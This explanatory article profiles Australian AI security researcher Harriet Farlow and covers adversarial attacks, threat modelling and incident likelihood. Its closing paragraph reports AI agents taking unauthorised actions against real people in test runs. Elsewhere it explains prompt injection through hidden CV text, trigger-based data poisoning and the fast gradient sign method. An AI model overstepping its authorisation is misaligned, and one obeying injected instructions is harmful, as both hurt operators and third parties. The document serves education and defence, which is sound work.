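# Harriet Farlow on AI security and adversarial machine learning

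## Farlow's career and what she means by AI security

Harriet Farlow is an Australian researcher in AI security, the protection of AI systems against deliberate attack. She worked in consulting, data science and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, before founding the company Mileva Security Labs in 2023. Her best-known claim is that AI systems are easy to attack in ways that ordinary cyber security does not cover, and that few of the organisations using them test for such attacks.

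The part about testing has had a little support from the start. In 2023 Farlow and Julie Banfield, then Mileva's chief technology officer, told the Australian government in *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy* that over 90% of surveyed business leaders used some kind of AI, while only a fraction of their businesses considered AI security or had heard of it. The paper they cite, by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, is based on interviews with 28 organisations, which is enough to show that the gap existed but hardly enough to measure it. In 2026 Speakers Associates, the speaker bureau that books her, still makes the same point without a figure, writing in *Harriet Farlow* that most security teams have no test for a model that somebody has poisoned in training or manipulated after release.

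### From physics to the AI Hub

Farlow studied physics and bioanthropology at the Australian National University and joined the consultancy Deloitte in 2016, where she worked on defence data projects for the Navy and Air Force. She then studied astrophysics and data science at Stanford, worked briefly as a data scientist at the University of Sydney, and moved to a New York start-up that taught companies to use new technologies. She said in UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, the fullest account of her career, that she preferred that job to consulting because she was teaching people to solve their own problems instead of solving one and leaving. Training has since been a large part of her own business.

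She returned to Australia because of the pandemic and joined the Signals Directorate, where she worked in three cyber security teams while studying for a master's degree in cyber security. In 2021 she began doctoral research at the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales (UNSW). She writes in her Sessionize speaker profile, *Harriet Farlow*, that she first encountered attacks on machine learning there. She had already worked in data science for years, and she told Croft (2024) that she could not believe most people building AI models had never been taught about these risks.

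She later became acting technical director of the agency's AI Hub, which brought her into contact with the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia's allies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Her colleagues there assumed that an adversary would try to exploit an AI system, but most of the private organisations she spoke to at conferences in 2022 had never heard of the problem. She founded Mileva to raise awareness of it. As she told UNSW BusinessThink, however, she was asking people to care about something new when "the only evidence for this was classified". Her later work on public incidents matters partly because outsiders cannot check classified evidence.

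It is unclear whether Farlow has finished her doctorate. *Harriet Farlow*, her speaker page for the Black Hat MEA security conference in December 2025, describes her as a PhD researcher. *Current research students*, a page on the website of her UNSW co-author Tim Lynar, lists her as one of his students in about 2025. The biography in her 2026 book has only the sentence "Her PhD is in adversarial machine learning", which could describe a candidate or a graduate. Speakers Associates lists the degree among her qualifications. No thesis or notice of an award seems to be public, so she was probably still a candidate at the end of 2025 and, if she now holds the degree, probably received it in 2026.

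### Mileva and its money

No Starch Press, the publisher of Farlow's *Practical AI Security* (2026), calls Mileva "Australia's first dedicated AI security company". The firm sells AI security assessment, advice and training, so Farlow has a commercial interest in people taking the risk seriously. For some years the business did not make money. It won more than $100,000 in grants in 2024 and, in 2025, a contract with the Australian Bureau of Statistics to write what Farlow describes as the first AI security policy for a government department outside national security, along with mandatory staff training.

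The contract nearly sank the business. As Farlow recounted in an interview with Pandagle (2026), in *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, the client paid only at the end of delivery, and she sold her house to keep the company afloat and her team paid. She also had to let most of that team go. Venture capital would have been the usual way through such a gap, and she had decided against it because she did not want pressure to put short-term profit ahead of long-term security outcomes. The worry is a reasonable one in a market where buyers cannot easily tell a good security product from a bad one. But the decision had a price, and she is open about it: she puts the near-collapse down to being too early to market and to "trying to bootstrap the whole thing", that is, paying for growth out of revenue. (The company did have some investment, UNSW BusinessThink reported, so the objection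 is to venture funds and not to outside money as such.)

### How a model learns, and where that lets an attacker in

Programmers write out the rules for ordinary software, but nobody can write down in code what makes a face Anna's. The developers of a facial recognition system instead collect photographs labelled with names and start from a model, which is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. They feed in a photograph, compare the model's output with the right name, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. After many repetitions, the model gives the right name for most new photographs as well. The weights now encode whatever pixel patterns separated one name from another in the training photographs, and these may not be the features a person would look at.

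An attacker can use this at several points. Adding photographs to the training set can change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. An attacker who can only stand in front of the camera can search for a pattern that greatly changes the formula's output but that a human guard would ignore. Because the weights can retain traces of the training photographs, someone who sends the finished system enough queries may recover part of that private data. None of these attacks requires a programming mistake. They exploit the same adaptability that makes machine learning useful, a point that UNSW Sydney's *PhD Scholarship on Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) makes about the models inside cyber defence systems.

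In the third chapter of her book *AI Threats* (No Starch Press), Farlow explains how AI systems differ from ordinary software. She begins with how hard it is to read a model, using a toy network that recommends wine as her example. The connections between two of its layers, one of 64 units and one of 32, have 64 × 32 = 2,048 weights, and someone reading those weights could not say why the model recommended a red. Large commercial models have billions. This also makes models hard to repair. A vendor can patch ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, but a weakness in a model can lie in the training data and across thousands of weights, so the team usually has to retrain the model, put extra defences around it, or watch it for signs of attack.

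She adds that models are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. This is true of chatbots, which usually pick each word partly at random, but much less true of image classifiers, which normally give the same answer to the same picture once trained. The randomness Farlow points to in image classifiers comes from their training. The last difference she gives is scale, meaning both the size of the models and the number of business processes that companies now connect to them.

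Farlow also qualifies her main claim in the chapter. She writes that much of what goes wrong in AI products comes from ordinary problems such as coding errors, outdated tools and poor security habits. One of her examples is a serious flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a widely used collection of code for running models. The library relied on a Python file format that can carry executable code, so an attacker could hide malware that would run when somebody loaded a saved model. The flaw is unrelated to how models learn, and a competent conventional security team could find and fix it. She also concedes that there is limited public evidence of attackers exploiting the catalogued flaws in AI systems, and that it is hard to tell whether attackers are not exploiting them or defenders are failing to notice.

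### Three terms

Farlow's vocabulary is easiest to see on a single system, say an airport gate that opens when it recognises a traveller's face.

The 2023 submission uses *adversarial machine learning* to mean the offensive side of the field, the ability to hack machine learning algorithms by exploiting inherent weaknesses in how they learn. (Researchers commonly use the term for the study of defences too.) At the gate, a traveller could attack the system by wearing specially patterned glasses that make it identify them as somebody else. Farlow and Banfield use the glasses as their example, based on research from 2016. In the book, Farlow groups such attacks by whether they disrupt a system, deceive it or make it disclose information.

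*AI security* covers the technical and governance practices that protect an AI system from a deliberate adversary. The airport practises it when it tests the gate against such glasses before opening day, controls who may alter the training photographs, and names a person responsible for both. Much of Farlow's paid work, such as the Bureau of Statistics policy, is in governance.

*AI safety* concerns harm that the system causes without anybody attacking it. If the gate keeps turning away travellers from one ethnic group because the training photographs contained few people like them, that is a safety failure. Farlow's account of safety has widened. In 2023 she and Banfield tied it to biased data and poorly designed systems. By 2026, in *Practical AI Security*, she also included misaligned goals and overreach, which is closer to how researchers worried about advanced AI use the word.

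The difference between AI safety and AI security is therefore intent, which is not always visible. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a customer's files. This is a safety failure if the assistant misread a request, and a security failure if it followed instructions that a stranger hid in an email, a technique called prompt injection. An investigator may not know at first which happened. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different remedies. Better training data does little against an opponent who studies the system and adapts.

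Farlow takes AI safety seriously. In the Future of Life Institute's *Harriet Farlow*, she explained why she cares about existential safety and described herself as "excited but apprehensive" about AI, though she has since argued that security professionals should put AI security first. The book has about 38 pages on safety and 34 on defences against attack, according to the page numbers in its table of contents, reproduced by the Czech book catalogue obalkyknih.cz.

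### Talks, videos and a book

Farlow has spent most of her career explaining AI security to audiences who had not asked about it. She told Pandagle that in 2021 she was often the only person giving dedicated AI security talks at mainstream cyber security conferences. A typical talk, *How to Hack an AI*, was for security practitioners with no background in machine learning. She explained how models work, then showed the audience the glasses, stickers that disguise objects from image classifiers, and noise containing messages that speech-to-text software picks up but people cannot hear. In 2024 she moved to bigger stages, with a casino demonstration at BSides Las Vegas and a main-stage talk at the hacker conference DEF CON.

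On YouTube she is HarrietHacks, and she often jokes that she missed the boat on computer hacking and so hacks AI instead. The channel reaches people well outside the security industry. In *AI versus Marshy #33*, a newsletter that explains AI trends to general readers, Marshy recommended it as a crash course. She and Tania Sadhani host *The AI Security Podcast* with Mileva's support. It had 52 episodes by March 2026, according to Podstatus' *The AI Security Podcast* (2026). Some episodes are about careers or starting a company. Others explain, in plain language, the threat report that Mileva publishes every two weeks. Each report lists at least a dozen newly catalogued flaws in AI products.

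Farlow's longest work is the 392-page *Practical AI Security*, which No Starch Press published in June 2026 after first announcing it as *The AI Security Handbook*. Its ten chapters are divided into three parts, covering how models work and what threatens them, then attacks and defences, and finally the wider field, including red teaming (authorised attacks that test a system), safety and governance. Readers can carry out the attacks themselves by running more than 30 demonstrations in Python. The publisher aims the book at security staff who are new to AI and machine learning engineers who are new to security.

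That double audience is the main complaint in Joe Lopes's review of *Practical AI Security* (2026) on lopes.id. Lopes, who works in security operations, praised the opening chapters and the use of real incidents, and called the threat-modelling section a masterclass. But he found the security chapters shallow and thought Farlow mostly pictured a reader whose company trains its own models. He found little on what a company that buys access to GPT or Claude needs to know: how to connect the model safely to its own data, filter what goes in and out, and log it all.

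### Literacy before controls

It is odd that Farlow left the gap Lopes found, because she regularly meets companies that buy other firms' AI. She told UNSW BusinessThink that when she raises AI security with potential clients, they often answer that they use Microsoft, so Microsoft is responsible for security. She considers this one of the most common misconceptions about AI security. She advises such companies to assess the risk of every tool, including products that switch on AI features by default, to document where data flows, and to decide who is responsible. She also says staff should know what they may and may not put into ChatGPT, and why.

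Pandagle asked Farlow which controls large companies most often lack when they adopt AI quickly, and she replied that the most common gap "isn't technical — it's literacy". In her view, leaders deploy systems without understanding how they behave or where they fail, and the controls they then buy are superficial because nobody well informed chose them. The interview's summary makes the stronger claim that most AI security failures begin with a literacy gap, but Farlow was describing only what companies lack when they start out. Both claims rest on her experience with clients, not on a count of cases.

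Farlow proposes training executives with realistic attack scenarios instead of click-through slides. She wants to sharpen their judgement, not turn them into engineers. She judges the training by changes in behaviour, such as a board starting to treat AI security as its own responsibility, rather than by quiz scores. That is a sensible measure, but she has offered no before-and-after figures.

Farlow's own remarks also show a limit to what literacy can do. In 2024 she told Croft that companies had very little information to act on, because most of it was in research papers that data scientists and security staff found hard to implement. An executive who understood the problem perfectly would still have had little to act on, and would still own a model that nobody can simply patch. Literacy probably does come first, because a company will not pay for a defence against an attack it has never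 heard of. How much protection that defence provides depends on how the attacks work.

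## How adversarial attacks work, and the casino demonstration

Farlow groups attacks into the 3 D's: disrupt, deceive and disclose. Disrupting a model makes it fail, deceiving it makes it give an answer the attacker chose, and disclosure attacks make it leak information about its training data or inner workings. In her earlier *How to Hack an AI* talks, including one at the SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit in 2023, she used a longer list that mixed methods with effects: poisoning data before training, evading classification, leaking confidential information and hijacking a model's function.

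The 3 D's probably suit security staff better, because each threatens one of the three aims they already work towards. Disruption threatens availability (a system works when people need it), deception threatens integrity (its data and outputs are correct), and disclosure threatens confidentiality (only authorised people can read what it holds).

### What the attacker controls

The simplest way to disrupt a model is to overload it with requests, which are all the attacker controls. A program sends thousands of them through the interface that other software uses to reach the model, and real users wait while the model processes them. In the chapter on threats that No Starch Press has put online, Farlow describes a variant for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. If an agent's output goes back into it as input without safeguards, an attacker may be able to push the agent into a harmful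 loop.

Disclosure can also result from ordinary requests. Suppose a facial recognition service accepts anyone's photographs and returns a name with a confidence score. An attacker submits a grey blur, alters it slightly, keeps the changes that raise the score for Anna, and repeats this many times. If the model is simple enough, the blur can come to resemble Anna's face, even though the attacker has never seen it. Researchers call this model inversion.

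An attacker who controls part of a model's training data can deceive the model by data poisoning. They might add photographs of various people wearing a yellow badge, all labelled "Anna", so that the model learns to identify anyone wearing a yellow badge as Anna. The model then works normally until someone wearing one arrives at the gate. Farlow notes in the same chapter that tampering that shows only when a specific trigger is present is much harder to find than tampering that makes a model worse overall. She opens her book with several real attacks, including the poisoning of a malware classifier from the security company McAfee.

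In prompt injection, the attacker controls some of the text that a language model reads. The model receives its operator's instructions and, say, a job applicant's CV as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from material to assess. An applicant can therefore add a line in white letters on a white background telling the model to rank them first, and the model may do so (deception). A different hidden line could make the model reveal its operator's confidential instructions (disclosure) or send it into a loop (disruption). The 3 D's describe results, so the technique used in an attack does not determine which D it belongs under.

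Some attacks are hard to classify as either disruption or deception. Farlow defines deception as making the model predict a target of the attacker's choosing, which covers a traveller whom the airport gate identifies as Anna. If the gate merely fails to recognise the traveller, her definition makes the attack disruption, although most security engineers would call a wrong answer from a working system an integrity failure. The distinction is partly a matter of labels, but impersonation is also much harder than avoiding recognition, because there are far fewer ways to look like one particular person to a camera than to stop looking like yourself.

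### The adversarial example

With an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the model and its training data alone and changes only what goes into the finished system. Farlow and Banfield date the discovery to 2014, when researchers showed that small, specially calculated changes to an image could drastically change a model's answer. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy then found a very cheap way to calculate them, the fast gradient sign method, which they published in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015):

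x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel brightness values, and x′ is the altered image. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry for each pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel slightly would increase the loss and negative if it would decrease it. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The attacker picks ε, a small number that is the most any pixel may change.

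The attacker reverses the training process by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the photograph to make the output more wrong. The limit on changes applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker does the most damage by changing every pixel by the full amount allowed, including those that matter only a little. This is why the attacker uses only the sign of the gradient.

A made-up example shows why such small changes are enough. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A score above zero means "Anna" and a score below zero means "not Anna". It has 100 inputs, each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a photograph of Anna scores 0.3. The attacker now moves every input by 0.05 against the sign of its weight, so inputs with positive weights go down and inputs with negative weights go up. Each move takes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 off the score.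 A hundred of them take off 0.5, the score drops to −0.2, and the classifier's answer is "not Anna". (The formula gives exactly these moves. The loss rises as the score falls, so each entry of the gradient has the opposite sign to its weight.)

The attack works because all the small changes push the score in the same direction. If each input instead moved up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.05, far too little to change the answer. The attack also gets easier as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, moving each input by slightly more than 0.0003 would be enough, and an ordinary photograph has far more than 10,000 pixels.

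Large neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that the networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. In their best-known example, a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for a person to notice.

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient directly. Without them, an attacker can estimate the gradient by sending many queries, or can develop an attack on a similar model, which often works on the target too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current ways of hardening a model are expensive and make it less accurate.

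### In front of a camera

All of this assumes that the attacker can give the model the exact numbers in x′, which is sometimes possible. Biometric Update's *Def Con contest pits hackers against facial recognition systems* describes a contest in which participants got online access to a facial recognition model and ten sets of celebrity headshots, and tried to fool the model by editing the image files. A traveller at an airport gate can't do this, because the camera produces the numbers, and they change with the light, the distance and the angle of the head. The software then finds the face, lines it up and extracts its features before comparing it with any other face. A change of a fraction of a brightness level would be lost in this process.

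People who attack cameras therefore usually accept that their changes will be visible. They change a small area by a large amount and calculate a pattern that works across many views.

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues did this in 2016 with patterned glasses, which Farlow now regularly uses as an example. They confined the pattern to the frames, where they could change the colours as much as they liked. They calculated it from several photographs of the wearer so that it would still work if the wearer moved slightly, and they favoured smooth patches of colour that a printer could reproduce and a camera could pick up. In one test, the model identified a male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich.

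The result was impressive, but the researchers obtained it in easy conditions. They knew how the model worked inside. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also kept the wearer and the camera in fixed positions under ideal lighting. Conditions would be quite different for a person walking through a casino.

### The casino talk

In August 2024 Farlow gave a talk, twice in four days, on the premise that a crew planning a heist like those in the *Ocean's* films should now include somebody who hacks AI. She joked in the abstract for the first version, BSides Las Vegas' *On Your Ocean's 11 Team, I'm the AI Guy (or Girl)* (2024), that her local intelligence agencies would not let her play with their biometric systems, so she got the next best thing, the cooperation of Casino Canberra, the only casino in her city.

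Farlow had a serious reason for choosing casinos. In DEF CON's *On Your Ocean's 11 Team, I'm the AI Guy (technically Girl)* (2024), she wrote that many large casinos already used AI to watch the floor and monitor play, that smaller ones were starting to, and that only a couple of companies in the world supplied the software. If that is right, a weakness in one product could expose much of the industry.

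The two abstracts describe slightly different feats. For DEF CON, Farlow wrote that she had bypassed the casino's own facial recognition, surveillance and gameplay monitoring. For BSides, she listed facial recognition, retina scanners and surveillance systems, and said she was using the casino's cooperation "plus some of my own equipment". The BSides outline has three demonstrations, against facial recognition, a retina scan and voice recognition. In the facial recognition demonstration, she planned to show how to create an attack that evades recognition and explain which technical trade-offs make it more or less effective.

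The retina scanner and the voice system appear only in the abstract that mentions Farlow's own equipment, so they were probably hers and not the casino's. This distinction was soon lost when the newsletter tl;dr sec (2024), in a summary of more than 60 AI talks from that week's conferences, reported that Farlow had tested the casino's biometrics and bypassed retina scanners, among other things. The summary was based on the abstracts, so it is not independent confirmation.

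Recordings of Farlow giving both versions are on YouTube, but no slides or written results seem to be public. In the abstracts, she claims that she got past the systems, but she gives no success rate, number of attempts, camera distance, lighting or product names. She also doesn't state there whether the casino's systems were running live with staff watching, or how much the casino told her about them in advance, which matters because an outside thief would not have had the owner's help.

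It would also be useful to know how the facial recognition system performed without the attack. If it often missed people anyway, or if plain sunglasses would have worked just as well, a successful evasion shows that the system was weak but not that adversarial machine learning defeated it. Impersonating a chosen person would be much stronger evidence, because that rarely happens by luck, but the face demonstration in the BSides outline is about evasion.

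The claim is still plausible, and other researchers at the same round of conferences did something similar, with more of their method on record. According to tl;dr sec, Ryan Tracey, Kasimir Schulz and Tom Bonner of the security company HiddenLayer attacked the AI that detects people in a popular family of security cameras. They took full control of the device, worked out the manufacturer's private format for storing the model, and then attacked both the model and the camera so that a person could evade detection without a suspicious disguise. Much of this was conventional hacking, and it gave them the model itself, which is what an attacker most wants before calculating an adversarial example.

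Farlow's talk is good evidence that a skilled person with the owner's cooperation can get past some systems of this kind, but weak evidence of how vulnerable a typical casino is.

### Schneier's doubt, and tests on people who walk

The security writer Bruce Schneier's doubts about adversarial clothing also apply to demonstrations like these. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, which does not mention Farlow, Schneier (2026) worried that the patterned clothes companies sell to people who want to avoid surveillance are "mostly security theater". He argued that nobody has reason to trust them without serious testing, and that even after testing, a new version of the recognition software may defeat the pattern. According to Strike's *DEFCON 34*, Bill Swearingen gave a similar demonstration at DEF CON in 2026, of fabric patterns that stop surveillance cameras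 from detecting the wearer as a person.

Schneier's objection weakens the case for the clothes more than it weakens Farlow's warning. A protester in a patterned jacket needs it to work on every camera all day, whereas a thief needs only one camera to fail once and may be able to practise. An attack that works one time in ten is therefore already a problem for a casino. But Schneier's point about new versions also applies to Farlow's warning, since a bypass from 2024 is weak evidence about the software a casino runs now. Passing a test in 2024 is equally weak evidence that a casino is safe now, which is a reason to test again after each update.

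The live-camera study by Petrelli and colleagues shows how much the conditions matter. They asked six product designers, who hadn't been told how the technology worked, for ways to avoid being recognised, and got 120 ideas. The researchers tested 50 of these on themselves in front of a camera, and 19 defeated every combination of software and camera they used. They turned the 19 into seven disguises, including patterned snoods, dusty safety goggles and hats that throw light on the face, and had 14 people wear them along a corridor, around a hall and up to a control gate. Recognition worked poorly in the corridor and the hall, so they ran a larger test with 39 people at the gate.

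In the researchers' early trials, every disguise that succeeded hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while masks that left those visible failed. They found this without calculating a gradient, so a demonstration of evasion needs a comparison with an ordinary disguise. Some results also contradicted published ones, including work on patterned masks over the nose and mouth. Simplifying the disguises so that volunteers could wear them comfortably "drastically compromised" how well they worked, so a disguise that succeeds in a laboratory may be too bulky to wear into a casino.

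The study has limits as a guide to casinos. To protect the volunteers' privacy, the researchers used only open-source software running on their own machine, and they acknowledge that commercial systems perform better. They also did not test Farlow's speciality, patterns calculated against a particular model. They accept that such attacks work well on digital images but say that tests on those images miss the complexity of live recognition.

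Facial recognition has meanwhile improved. Petrelli and colleagues cite a British police trial from 2018 in which only 8 of the system's 42 matches were correct. In a later police study, on a sunny day in London with a controlled group of people, the system correctly identified 89%. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much recognition improved, but the researchers also saw improvement in their own tests between 2021 and 2024. A disguise that worked in an old demonstration would therefore probably work less well today.

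Ariel Herbert-Voss, a co-founder of the AI Village at DEF CON, has argued that most popular attacks on AI target the algorithm and ignore the system around it, and that this approach fails in realistic cases such as facial detection. Herbert-Voss recommends that testers attack the data-processing pipeline instead. The HiddenLayer team's attack through the camera fits that advice. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that defenders may be able to remove the risk through other design choices, without making the model robust. For example, patterned glasses that fool a casino's camera every time are much less of a threat if the casino checks a membership card before opening the high-rollers' room.

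## Assessing the risk to an AI system and estimating how likely incidents are

Before a casino pays for a membership check, it needs to know which attacks on its cameras are likely and which would cost it most. Farlow's method for this is threat modelling, which she adapts from ordinary cyber security to AI in the third chapter of *Practical AI Security*. A team draws a diagram of the system, marks where trusted parts meet untrusted ones, lists what could go wrong in each part, and ranks these threats by likelihood and impact. The team's report should also recommend defences.

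### Threat modelling a chatbot

The simpler of Farlow's two diagrams shows a model that users can reach only through an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Suppose an electricity company uses this design for a chatbot that answers questions about bills. (The company is invented, but the parts and connections are Farlow's.)

A customer types a question into a web browser. The request goes to the API endpoint, which checks the customer's login and looks up what they may see. The endpoint then passes the question to a language model, or to a component that searches a vector store (a database that finds documents by meaning instead of exact words). The answer comes back through the endpoint.

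Farlow divides the diagram into three zones. The browser is low trust, because anyone could be typing, and the API layer is medium trust. The databases and the model are high trust, because the company controls them and can reasonably assume that the data there is accurate. But if the company adds customers' emails to the vector store so that a chatbot can look up old complaints, the high-trust zone contains text written by people outside the company. An instruction hidden in an email could then reach the model without anyone typing it into the chat window. The team therefore has to mark where each piece of text came from as well as where it is stored.

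Farlow draws the threats from two public sources. MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, arranged by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage, from reconnaissance to final impact. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes numbered lists of the ten most serious risks to different kinds of system. Farlow thinks newcomers to security will struggle to place the ATLAS stages on a diagram, so she regroups the threats under six parts of the system and tags each with its OWASP number. (Readers should check her machine learning tags before copying them. She has data poisoning as number one, whereas OWASP's 2023 list has input manipulation first and poisoning second.)

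For the electricity company, the six parts might give the threats below. The last column, which is not Farlow's, shows who could act on each threat if the company rented its model from a vendor.

| Part | Example of a threat | Who could act if the model is rented |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone plants a false refund rule in the help documents | The company, for its documents; the vendor, for training data |
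| Model | A customer's message overrides the chatbot's instructions | Both |
| Supply chain | An attacker slips malicious code into a library that the chatbot uses | Each, for its own software |
| Infrastructure | A flood of requests makes the chatbot unavailable | Mostly the company |
| Outputs | An answer or a log reveals another customer's address | Mostly the company |
| Operators | A thief uses an administrator's password | The company, for its own staff |

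Farlow leaves readers to rank the threats as their organisation's next step. Customers will almost certainly try to talk the chatbot out of its instructions, because it is easy to try. If the chatbot can only explain bills, the damage may be no worse than an embarrassing screenshot. The theft of an administrator's password is less likely but could expose every customer's records, so it probably belongs higher on the list. The order changes if the company later lets the chatbot issue refunds. Farlow advises teams to update their threat models regularly, and a new capability like this is a good reason to do so.

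The ranking also depends on who might attack. Farlow recommends a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that sorts attackers into five levels. The lowest is roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is a state operation with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. An electricity company's billing chatbot has to withstand attackers at the lowest level every day, but few such companies need to plan for the highest.

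If the chatbot starts giving instructions to other AI agents, Farlow suggests using MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO has seven layers: the underlying model, its data, the software that lets agents plan and use tools, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of people and other agents. Her example is OWASP's analysis of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools and data. The OWASP researchers found threats including a rogue server that impersonates a legitimate one and logs that are incomplete or altered. These two threats are worse in combination, because a rogue server could tell a refund agent to pay the attacker and the company might find no record of where the instruction came from.

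### Does the method work for a company that rents its model?

The API diagram is only partly a counterexample to the complaint Lopes made in July 2026, that the book is mostly for companies that train their own models. "API-only" describes what the user can reach. The organisation in the diagram still controls the model, which is in its high-trust zone. A company that sends its customers' questions to GPT or Claude would have to draw the model outside its own boundary, then ask what the vendor keeps and what happens when the vendor changes the model. Farlow notes that the threats to a start-up building on GPT would differ from those to a multinational selling AI products, but she doesn't work through the differences.

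Her method transfers better than her diagram. An electricity company that rents its model still controls its documents, logins, logs and staff, and Farlow also tells companies to assess their suppliers before adopting a product and regularly afterwards. What Lopes wanted was the next step, such as how to keep poisoned documents out of a vector store or how a firewall for a language model works. A threat model can tell the company that it needs these defences without telling it how to build them. (Lopes also wrote that Farlow leaves out sandboxing, which confines an agent to the files and tools it needs. She does warn in the third chapter that attackers may break out of a badly designed sandbox, but doesn't explain how to build a good one.)

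### Scoring severity

Security teams rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Farlow wants to keep AI flaws within existing frameworks where possible, but she finds CVSS poorly suited to them.

Attacks on AI often succeed only some of the time. Suppose a certain message overrides a chatbot's instructions in 5% of attempts. An attacker who can try 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the company blocks the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 23%. The severity of the weakness therefore depends partly on how many attempts the attack needs, which Farlow calls its noisiness, and on how many the attacker gets before somebody notices. The current version of CVSS lets an assessor record that an attacker may need several attempts, but not how often they succeed.

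Attacks also transfer unevenly between AI models. Every copy of one version of a program normally has the same flaw, but a message that overrides one model's instructions may fail on another model, or on the same model with different instructions. Farlow mistakenly lists transferability among the factors behind a CVSS score, but CVSS has no such measure. Uneven transfer still makes scoring difficult, because a single score for the message would be too high for some chatbots and too low for others.

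Her objection about privileges is weaker. CVSS scores take into account the level of access an attacker needs, and Farlow argues that AI models have no conventional privilege levels because many attacks need only public or API access. But CVSS has a value for attacks that need no privileges, and it suits a public chatbot. It is harder to account for what the chatbot itself is allowed to do. A stranger who takes control of a chatbot that can issue refunds can, in effect, issue refunds too. Farlow comes close to this point when she asks for scores that reflect an agent's autonomy and whether a person has to approve its actions. OWASP began work on a separate AI Vulnerability Scoring System in 2025.

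For conventional flaws in AI software, CVSS works much as it always has. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 6,086 catalogued flaws in AI products, of which 3,257 had severity scores. Nearly half of those scores were high or critical. But the electricity company can't use a severity score, however good, to estimate how often to expect an attack.

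### The AI Security Likelihood project

Farlow started a research project to fill that gap. MINT Lab's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis* explains that there was much research on how severe AI security incidents could be but very little on how likely they were. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that funds work on emerging technology, gave the project USD 50,000. Farlow led it, and her podcast co-host, Sadhani, was the researcher. Seth Lazar of the MINT Lab at the Australian National University (ANU) and Tim Lynar of UNSW Canberra advised them. They planned an open database of incidents with an analysis of likelihood, as well as articles and talks.

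Farlow and Sadhani released an interim report and part of the dataset in late 2024. In *Episode 14* of their podcast, they asked listeners for more data and for advice on the risk modelling. MINT Lab's *MINT Seminar Dec 5* describes the method as combining real-world data with Bayesian modelling, in which an analyst starts with a rough estimate and revises it as evidence comes in. The aim was to estimate how often different types of incident might occur, so that organisations could decide which defences to pay for first.

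The final report, Farlow and Sadhani's *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?*, followed in 2025. CastFox, a podcast directory, dates the episode about it to 4 August. According to Farlow's Black Hat MEA speaker page, the team spent a year searching incident databases, added detail to the 91 AI security incidents they found, and applied several statistical techniques. Farlow used the results to argue that cyber security will soon become part of AI security.

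Only summaries of the final report are readily available. They contain no estimates and leave out the years the 91 incidents cover, the rule for including an incident, and the details of the statistical model. The project therefore shows that such incidents happen, but not how likely one is for any particular organisation. Sadhani later gave an online talk called *Can open-source data improve how we estimate AI Security Incident likelihood?*

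### Why the estimate is hard

A made-up example, not from the project, shows how a Bayesian estimate works and how it can go wrong. An analyst wants to know how often chatbots like the electricity company's suffer a security incident. Before seeing any data, the analyst guesses about one incident for every ten years that a chatbot runs. The analyst expresses this guess as a Gamma(1, 10) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible yearly rate is. The guess affects the final estimate about as much as having seen one incident in ten years would.

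The analyst then follows ten chatbots for two years, which makes 20 system-years, and records three incidents. If incidents arrive at random at a steady average rate, the update is simple addition:

Gamma(1 + 3, 10 + 20) = Gamma(4, 30)

The average rate is now 4/30, or about 0.13 incidents a year. Averaged over the possible rates, the chance of no incident next year is (30/31)⁴, or about 88%, so the chance of at least one is about 12%.

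If organisations report only half of their incidents, twenty system-years of records carry as much information as ten system-years of complete records, so the result is Gamma(4, 20). The chance of at least one incident rises to 1 − (20/21)⁴, or about 18%. The analyst has still seen only three incidents, but the estimate has risen by half because of an assumption about reporting that is hard to check.

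The number of systems matters even more. If the three incidents had come from 200 system-years, with full reporting, the chance would be about 2%. Ninety-one incidents would mean one for every 110 system-years if they came from 10,000 system-years, but one for every 110,000 if they came from 10 million. Incident databases rarely record how many systems were exposed, so an analyst using one can't tell which rate applies.

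Testers can calculate an incident rate because they know how many times they ran a test. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran one hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, or 8%, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. This rate is hard to apply elsewhere because a single model took 17 of the 19 actions. It also doesn't measure how often AI systems are attacked.

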